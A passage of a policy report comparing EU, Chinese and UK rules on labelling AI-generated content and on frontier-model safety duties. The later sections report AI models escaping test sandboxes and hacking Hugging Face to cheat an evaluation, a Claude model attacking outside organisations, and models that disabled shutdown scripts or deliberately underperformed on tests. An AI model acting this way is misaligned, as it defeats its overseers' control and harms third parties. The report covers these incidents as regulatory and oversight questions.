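According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July 2026 that the Code adequately covers the marking and labelling duties, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed this the next day. Signatories can now use the Code to demonstrate compliance anywhere in the EU, though signing it is not conclusive proof. The authorities will focus on whether signatories have followed the Code, and may reduce a fine for a company that has.

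Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties, but they must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission expects them to compare those methods with the Code point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. This puts some pressure on companies to sign, although the Code is formally voluntary.

The European Commission reports 266 signatories by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo signed both sections.

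Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Midjourney and xAI are not on the list. They may comply in other ways, so their absence is not evidence of a breach, but it means the Code does not yet bind some of the companies behind widely used image and video generators.

Some companies had already done part of the work before they signed the Code. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) links the decision to Google's existing SynthID watermark and its work on C2PA. Meta has had a policy for labelling AI-generated content since February 2024, according to its European policy chief, Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. These signatures show that the Code is acceptable to large companies that already have such measures, but they are weaker evidence that it has changed what those companies do.

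The guidelines, which have a different status from the Code, explain whom Article 50 covers. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but deferred formal adoption until the translations were ready, according to a communication (European Commission, 2026). By 5 November the official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) carried 22 translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

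### Dates, authorities and fines

The duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking and detection duty (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The extension applied only to that duty, so a chatbot launched in 2024 that also produced pictures had to identify itself as an AI from August, although its pictures could go unmarked until December. The transition has now ended, and the same rule applies to old and new systems.

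Nobody has to mark or label images, audio or video made before 2 August 2026. For text on matters of public interest, the labelling rule depends on the date of publication, so an article that an AI system wrote in July needs a label if a website publishes it in September without human review.

Each member state designates market surveillance authorities, which are mainly responsible for enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible instead where the same company provides both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Office enforces the rules on labelling deepfakes and text only if that company is also the deployer. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities.

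Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

The Commission's pages on the guidelines and on the signatories, last updated in November, mention no fine or order under Article 50. A national authority could have issued one that those pages don't mention. Still, four months is a short time to investigate and punish a company, and for most of that period the marking duty did not apply to older systems.

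### Criticisms and replies

Companies had little time to prepare. In late June, Garina (2026) pointed out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the guidelines were still a draft. The final text appeared 13 days before the duties began. The Omnibus gave providers of existing systems four more months to comply with the marking duty, but it gave no extension to deployers or to providers of new systems.

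Cost is another concern for industry, and the drafters made several concessions. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* (2026) reports that the second draft, in March 2026, eased the obligations on providers. According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), under an earlier version, companies that make generative models were expected to build marking into them. The final Code only encourages this. A small company can use a mark and a detector developed by others, but it remains responsible if they fail. Detection must be free, except that companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if the service is expensive to run. They may not charge regulators, journalists or researchers.

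Marking can also threaten privacy, particularly if a company keeps copies of all its system's outputs so that it can recognise them later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) notes that the Code calls on companies to protect privacy when logging outputs but does not explain in detail how. The Code partly addresses this risk by making logging optional. Companies that choose it may log only outputs for this purpose, must give users control over what is stored and for how long, and must delete the logs once they have served their purpose. These safeguards are fairly specific about users' rights but let companies decide how to implement them technically.

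Publishers worry that labels will make readers distrust work that an editor has checked. Publishers with real editorial control can use the exemption for text, however, so the title of PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) is too sweeping. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) explains that media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures to show that they qualify. Other signatories to the code need a policy and a named person or body with editorial responsibility, but they need not record each review. This reduces their paperwork but makes it difficult for an authority to establish whether anyone read a particular article before it was published.

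The most serious weakness for the public is that Article 50 does not stop platforms such as social networks from stripping the metadata from pictures that users upload, or require them to look for watermarks. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect synthetic content. It also points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the very largest ones to assess and reduce systemic risks such as disinformation. The measures the law lists include prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not AI made them. But very large platforms may choose other measures, and smaller ones have no duty under that law to assess and reduce these risks.

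## One AI-generated video under Chinese, EU and British rules

Suppose a company sells an AI video service in China, the EU and the UK. In each place, a political consultant uses it to generate a realistic 30-second clip falsely showing a finance minister announcing that cash withdrawals will stop on Monday. The consultant then posts the clip on a social network.

A correct label would not make the clip lawful. The European Commission warns that complying with Article 50 does not show that the use of an AI system or its output is legal. In China, impersonating a public figure can be illegal even with a label. The rules below concern only whether people can tell that the clip is artificial.

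### Generating the clip

In China the company must add a visible label to the clip's opening frames, because the clip could mislead the public, and the AIGC record required for all AI-generated content to its metadata. It must do both before the consultant receives the file. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a translation of the Labelling Measures, also requires the visible label in any downloaded or exported copy. If either label is missing, the company answers to the CAC or to the telecoms, police or broadcasting authorities.

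In the EU, the company must add a machine-readable mark to the video but does not have to add a visible label. If it has signed the Code, the mark consists of digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. If the mark is missing or too fragile, the company is liable and can be fined by a national authority, or by the AI Office if the company also built the underlying model.

The company has no such duty in the UK, and it could switch off its marks for British customers without breaking any labelling law. Even so, the British version of the video may well carry marks that the company developed for other markets. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that foreign rules may have "spillover benefits" for British consumers, and notes that Meta, TikTok and Google already have their own labelling protocols.

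### Posting and watching it

When the consultant posts the clip in China, he must declare that it is AI-generated. Even if he lies, the network must check the file. When it finds the AIGC record, it must put a notice beside the clip and add its own name and number to the record.

If the clip appears without any notice, the company, the consultant and the network may all be at fault. *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations*, a Chinese law journal paper, criticises the Labelling Measures for these overlapping responsibilities and their lack of remedies. It also finds that the effect of a labelling breach on liability for infringing someone's rights is hard to determine. None of the Measures' 14 articles covers whether a missing label would help the minister win damages.

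Under EU rules, the consultant is a deployer because he uses the service professionally, so he must label the clip visibly. If he works for a consultancy, the duty falls on the firm. A political party that commissions the clip is not a deployer if it leaves the firm to decide whether and how to use AI. The European Commission also expects deployers to take proportionate steps to keep the label visible when others distribute the clip, for example through contracts with distributors. The social network is not liable under the AI Act, even if its player crops the label out.

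A person with no professional purpose would have to declare the clip in China, as the consultant must, but would not have to label it in the EU.

British law does not require the consultant or the network to disclose that AI made the clip, but a consultant in London may still have to follow the EU rule. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the duty covers deployers outside the EU who foresee that people there will see their content, for example when they post a deepfake on the globally accessible internet. It does not cover a clip that reaches the EU through channels the consultant could not foresee or control. The guidelines are not binding, and a European authority would have trouble collecting a fine from a small firm in London. But if the Commission's reading is right, many British professionals who post deepfakes publicly already have a labelling duty under EU law.

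A viewer in China therefore sees a label for at least the first two seconds, plus the network's notice. A viewer in the EU sees the consultant's label and can check the file with the company's detector. A viewer in Britain sees only the labels or notices that the company, the consultant and the network have chosen to show.

### Satire, an unlabelled copy and a missing mark

Three changes to the example affect the outcome in different places.

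| Change | China | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip is satire | Little or no change | Consultant may disclose less intrusively | No change |
| Consultant wants a copy without a visible label | Company may agree, on conditions; consultant takes over the visible label | No change | No change |
| Network finds no mark | Notice becomes weaker or disappears | No change in anyone's duties | No change |

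If the minister in the clip promised to pay pensions in chocolate coins, EU rules would still require the consultant to disclose the use of AI, but he could do so in a way that didn't spoil the joke. According to Mondaq, the work must "evidently" be satirical, so he can't use this lighter disclosure if there is any ambiguity. The original clip about cash withdrawals probably wouldn't qualify even if he meant it as a joke, because someone who scrolled on after ten seconds might believe it and go to withdraw their money.

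None of the 14 articles of China's Labelling Measures mentions satire. The company could perhaps leave out the visible label by arguing that nobody would believe in chocolate pensions, so the clip could not confuse the public. That argument is an inference from the general test. Even if it succeeded, the network would still have to put a notice beside the clip, because the file would contain the AIGC record.

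A request for an unlabelled copy matters only in China, because the EU and the UK do not require the company to add a visible label. Article 9 lets the company provide one, but the metadata record stays in the file. Bond and Ren note that, read literally, the Measures then require the network to add a notice to the consultant's post, even though the company lawfully supplied the clip without one. They question whether this asks too much of platforms.

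Now suppose the consultant posts a screen recording of the clip, which has no metadata. In China, the network must then rely on his declaration or its own detectors, and can label the clip only as possibly or suspected AI-generated. If he doesn't declare it and the detectors miss it, viewers get no notice. The consultant has then broken the rule on declaring AI content, and may have broken the ban on maliciously removing labels. It is much harder to say whether the network has failed, because China sets no minimum detection rate.

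The AI Act did not require the EU network to look for a mark. The consultant must label the recording, just as he had to label the original. The hidden watermark might survive in the recording. If it doesn't, the authorities could ask whether the company's marks were as robust as technically feasible.

### What British law covers instead

British law deals mainly with particular harms, whatever tool produced the content. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to act against illegal content and to protect children from some legal but harmful material, such as pornography. A fake video of a finance minister does not fall into either category merely because AI generated it.

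If the clip showed the minister in an invented intimate scene, British law would be much stricter. Creating or requesting such an image of an adult is an offence, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. Narayan explains that platforms must therefore try to prevent these images from appearing, as well as remove them. The 2026 Act also criminalised making or supplying tools to generate them. Labelling the image as AI-generated is not a defence to these offences and does not remove the platform's duties. The EU's AI Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content, so British and EU legal duties are closer on intimate images than on labelling.

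The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but not standalone chatbots that do neither. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), gives an example. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images created by the chatbot Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

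On 8 December 2026 the government opened a consultation on closing this gap. The consultation runs until 26 January 2027 and covers image, video and audio generators. Companies brought under the Act would have to assess and reduce the risk that their service produces illegal content, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The video company in the example could therefore face new duties in Britain, but the proposals concern illegal content and would not require it to label a lawful clip.

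The main British advertising code prohibits misleading advertisements however the advertiser made them, so a fake minister recommending an investment fund would probably breach it. The code exempts advertisements whose principal function is to influence voters, which would exclude much of a political consultant's work. RPC's *Online Advertising Taskforce* reports that an industry working group on AI has also published a voluntary best practice guide, under a taskforce that DCMS chairs and the Advertising Standards Authority has joined.

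The British government set out its labelling policy in its March 2026 report on copyright and AI. It had received 11,520 responses to a consultation, and the vast majority of those who answered the labelling questions wanted labels on content made entirely by AI. Respondents disagreed about content made with some help from AI. Adobe wanted automatic labels only for wholly generated content, and warned that labelling every edited picture would devalue its creator's work. Pact, which represents film and television producers, wanted labels only where there was a tangible risk of harm. OpenAI said it had found workable methods for images, audio and video, but no accurate, hard-to-evade method for text.

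Most respondents, especially in the creative industries, favoured some form of regulation. The UK government chose instead to explore good practice with industry, watch what other countries do and work with international partners on "common solutions". Its stated reasons for labelling are to help consumers and to protect against disinformation and harmful deepfakes. These aims are close to those of the EU and China, although the UK has created no duty to label.

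The same report covers digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice. The government accepts that existing law does not cover every replica made without consent, and is considering a new personality right. That could help the minister more than a label would, because he could object to the clip itself.

British copyright law already bans people from removing metadata such as a work's author or terms of use, but only if they do so without permission and to help someone infringe copyright. Removing a mark that records only that AI made the clip would probably not break this rule.

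Ministers told the UK Parliament that a labelling taskforce would publish an interim report in autumn 2026, but the taskforce did not start until 8 December. According to DCMS's *AI Labelling Taskforce* (2026), the interim report is now due in January 2027 and the final report in March. The chair, John Collomosse, works for the University of Surrey and Adobe Research, and the members include people from the BBC, Meta, Spotify and the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia. They will consider how labels can survive when people share or modify content, and who should be responsible for that. The taskforce can only make recommendations, and the government will decide whether to legislate.

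At seven official consultation events on children's lives online, young people asked for compulsory AI labels more often than for anything else, according to Illingworth's *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* (2026). The UK government's response to the consultation did not mention labelling.

### Which parts fit together

| Part | China | EU | UK | Fit between China and the EU |
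|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | Provider adds it | Provider adds it | No duty | Match |
| Visible label on deceptive video | Provider adds it; user declares; platform adds a notice | Professional deployer adds it | No duty | Match in aim, but different people are responsible |
| Metadata fields | AIGC record; signature optional | Signed record under the Code | No duty | One file can probably hold both |
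| Hidden watermark | Optional | Second layer under the Code | No duty | One watermark can serve both |
| Position of label in a video | Opening frames, for 2 seconds | Start, after interruptions and at intervals where possible | No duty | A permanent label can meet both |
| Scope of marking | All AI-generated content | Exemptions, such as standard editing | No duty | China's universal rule has no full counterpart |
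| Platform detection | Platform must check and add notices | Encouraged under the AI Act | No duty to look for AI content as such | No counterpart in the AI Act |
| App store checks | Store checks labelling documents | None | None | No counterpart |
| Private users | Must declare AI content | Exempt from labelling | No duty | Differ |
| Satire | No exemption | Lighter disclosure | No duty | Differ |
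| Logs | Six months for copies without a visible label | Optional under the Code | No duty | No counterpart |

A company can comply with most of the differing rules in the lower half of the table by following the stricter one everywhere. For example, it could mark lightly edited clips in Europe as well as in China. But a record of who received each unlabelled clip is personal data, so a company that kept such logs for European customers just because China requires them would have to justify this under EU data protection law. It is simpler to keep these logs only for Chinese customers.

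### Could one file carry both marks?

The company can probably give every customer the same file, which would save effort. This is an inference from the two sets of rules, and neither regulator has confirmed it there.

The main obstacle is a clause in the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as GB 45438-2025. The clause allows a file to keep only one implicit label in its metadata. The standard defines a label as information showing that content is AI-generated, and the EU's signed record fits that definition. On a strict reading, a file with both records would therefore break the rule. But the standard also requires the metadata label to follow the AIGC format, which suggests that the limit applies only to AIGC records. This reading is more plausible, since the strict one would also prohibit ordinary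 C2PA data on any AI-generated file in China.

The EU rules allow a video's metadata to include the Chinese record. IPTC (2026), which develops metadata standards for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code does not name it. The Code encourages companies to include more information than the minimum and to keep any sensitive details in a separate part of the metadata. The Chinese record must include the provider's name or code. Bond and Ren mention that the code can be a company's registration code or a citizen's identity number. An identity number would raise privacy problems in Europe, but a company can use its registration code.

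The order in which the company writes the records also matters. A Chinese platform has to change the AIGC record when it adds its own details, which will look like tampering if the EU signature covers that record. The company could avoid this by leaving the AIGC record outside the signed part of the file, if its software and the C2PA specification allow it.

The visible labels are easier to combine. A label in large letters reading "AI生成" ("AI-generated"), with a translation for European viewers, could stay in a corner throughout the clip. It would contain the words China requires, and "AI" could be the main visual element, as the EU Code asks of signatories that design their own label. UK labelling policy doesn't prevent either the label or the marks.

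Such a file would achieve interoperability but not mutual recognition. A clip with only the EU mark would still lack the AIGC record when it reached a Chinese platform. If the uploader did not declare the clip as AI-generated, the platform could at most treat the C2PA data as a trace of AI and tell viewers that the clip was "suspected" of being AI-generated. The Chinese record would count as confirmation, even though it is unsigned and easier to forge than the signed C2PA record.

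## Frontier safety duties in the EU

The AI Act places a second set of duties, separate from the Article 50 labelling duties, on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The company behind the fake finance minister clip would also have these duties if it had built such a model. Providers have had them since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

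### Which models have systemic risk

The basic test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge, Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, adds a presumption that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would pass the threshold in about 12 days.

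Article 52, in the same European Commission edition, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and the computing used. The European Commission also lists test results, the number of users and access to tools. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

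The threshold is contested because the amount of computing used in training is only a proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing, and the law firm Pinsent Masons discusses the measure in connection with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for this. A model could match the best available and stay below 10^25. The presumption would not apply, and much would depend on whether the Commission noticed the model and designated it. The threshold can also cover models that are no longer at the frontier, since a model that was there two years ago remains above the threshold after better ones have overtaken it.

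Counting operations still has some merit, because a developer can calculate the total before training starts, whereas test scores are available only once the model exists. The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

### The four duties

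Article 55, on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act site, sets out what providers of these models must do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the duties in plainer terms:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
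- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

Publishing a model under an open-source licence does not remove any of these duties. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

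The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. For guidance on both, most large developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the 2025 Code), which is separate from the labelling code of 2026. Of the 2025 Code's three chapters, only the one on safety and security is specific to models with systemic risk.

### The safety and security chapter, step by step

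*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires a company that signs its safety chapter to first write a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company will test its models and what it will do about the results, and estimate when it expects to build a model more dangerous than any it already has. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

Next the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

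- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or to democratic processes.

For each risk, it then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses questions about nerve agents may still be able to answer them. They must also try to keep the model from deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days long enough for most evaluations. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

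The company compares the results with risk tiers it has defined. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a company might set one tier at a model that speeds up a skilled hacker's work and the next at a model that can break into a well-defended network alone. The company must add a safety margin in case its tests have missed something or its safeguards fail.

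The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. This commitment is stricter than anything in the labelling code, since it can mean giving up a product. But the company defines "acceptable", so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions without either one breaking the 2025 Code.

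In a model report to the AI Office, the company must justify its decision, describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and provide its test results with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

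Companies must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith submit a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so officials may first read the full safety case three weeks after the public has started using the model. The 2025 Code does not require officials to approve a release.

### Outside evaluators and security

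Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. They must not depend on the company financially or be under its control, and they need expertise in the risk and proper information security. They do not have to be European. An evaluator's report for another government could therefore also count in the EU if the evaluator and the tests meet these conditions, which would make the regimes interoperable in a small but useful way.

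A company can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip outside testing if it looks for qualified testers early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is understandable, since few organisations can test a model for biological weapons risks, but the shortage of testers also makes the exception easier to use.

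Security measures must protect the model against at least two kinds of attacker. One is an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The other is an insider, such as an employee or the model itself, so the measures include keeping models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). These protections are unnecessary once the company has published the model for anyone to download.

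### Incident deadlines

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm and is counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
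| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that may never build a model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the list covers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

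Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still not on the list more than a year later, although it has signed the labelling code. Under both codes, companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission says signatories can withdraw at any time.

### What the Commission can do

For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet implemented everything. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). As with labelling, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

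The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and intends to use its formal powers where these are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

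It is doubtful whether the office has enough staff. Stan (2026) puts the team at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also helped write an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The letter objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and calls for officials to be able to verify claims about computing and test results. This is a fair criticism of the 2025 Code, under which the company sets the tiers, makes the decision and supplies most of the evidence.

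### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Stan, they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

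The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews, adds that the office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, Uuk reports. It also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

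Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

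### Does the law cover a model that is still in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act has an exemption for research. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and Article 2(8) also puts this kind of activity outside the Act's scope. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers such tests. If they are right, a developer could run a dangerous model inside the company for months before the EU could intervene.

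Other parts of the law suggest the opposite. The duty to notify the Commission can begin before a model is finished, let alone released, and the risks a provider must assess include those from development. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also refers to Recital 97, which relaxes the rules for purely internal use but not for models with systemic risk. However, a recital only helps to interpret the law, and using a finished model internally is not quite the same as testing an unfinished one.

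The 2025 Code is clearer. Its signatories, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. An incident in which a model hacks another company would seem to fall under the five-day reporting deadline. But the Code cannot extend the Act's scope, so its terms are better evidence of what the companies accepted than of what the law requires.

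The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would directly challenge the exemption. The Commission may find it easier to ask whether both companies reviewed the safety cases for similar models they have on the European market. Under the 2025 Code, a serious incident with one model is a reason for such a review. This narrower case would not require the Commission to decide whether the exemption covers the tests, but it would also not establish whether the EU can regulate a model before its release.

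### Chinese developers

None of the best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, is on the Commission's list of signatories to the 2025 Code. It is not publicly known whether the AI Office has contacted any of them. The reports on the incidents name only OpenAI and Anthropic, and Mätzler does not identify the companies that received the August requests, which could have included a Chinese company.

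The question matters in practice because European companies use Chinese models. Zhang Ying (2026) mentions in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product software. A Chinese provider of a model with systemic risk has the same duties on the EU market as an American one, even if anyone can download the model for free.

The major Chinese model developers have not signed the labelling code either, and Zhang sees them as caught between two governments. Signing could help them sell in Europe but might prompt Beijing to restrict the export of their most advanced models. Not signing means higher compliance costs and less influence over the rules. This is Zhang's reading of their incentives, not an explanation from the companies. The argument would apply more strongly to the 2025 Code, because signing it would require them to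 give a foreign regulator a detailed account of what their best models can do.

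## Frontier safety rules in China

China's binding rules mostly apply to services that companies offer to the public, whereas the EU's frontier safety duties apply to models. A developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot therefore faces more checks when it launches a chatbot than when it releases the underlying model for download. Chinese officials have written a good deal since 2024 about the dangers of the most advanced models, but nearly all of it is non-binding guidance.

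### Checks on public services

The interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, may require a company to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers its service to the public. The CAC enforces these requirements. Its 2026 campaign targeted unregistered models, among other things, and the Sichuan company whose mini-program the CAC ordered offline had skipped the assessment.

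China's AI regulation is largely about content. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify control of politically sensitive material as the main reason for the country's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, compared Chinese AI tests with foreign ones. According to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the safety organisation Concordia AI, CAICT found that the methods overlap, but that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. A chatbot that refuses every forbidden political question could therefore do very well on a Chinese test and still be able to write a working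 computer virus.

In September 2025, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released an emergency-response guide for AI incidents. It sorts incidents into content security, data security and cyberattacks, with four levels of severity, and tells service providers to notify regulators of significant cases. A model teaching someone hacking techniques counts as a content incident, alongside illegal information. The guide does not cover loss of control.

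In the journal *Science*, a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry specialists, including a DeepSeek employee, wrote that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, AI Safety in China reports. The open-source exemption is important because the leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. The group suggested more caution with frontier models, since misuse of open ones could be extreme.

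China's rules now cover some AI research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which must review projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that much depends on supporting standards that CAICT and another institute still have to write. Those standards could affect whether committees examine risks such as a new model helping someone make a nerve agent, or focus on procedural matters such as consent forms.

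The new Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, gives developers no new duties, despite the law's high legal rank. It commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring.

The courts may matter more. In an opinion from autumn 2026, the Supreme People's Court held that providers of generative AI software are liable for harm only if they were at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). If judges measure that care against technical standards, voluntary safety guidance could gain some legal weight.

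### Three editions of the Safety Governance Framework

That guidance starts with the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has published an edition every September since 2024 under the direction of the CAC, but none is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. The third, published on 14 September 2026, is another technical document.

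The change over three years is clearest on loss of control. In Framework 1.0, TC260 would not rule out that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Framework 2.0 added that such a system might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. Framework 2.0 also made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

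TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moves from speculation to reported events. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop, models that deliberately underperformed once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. It names no company, but the last case closely resembles the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The preface also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control.

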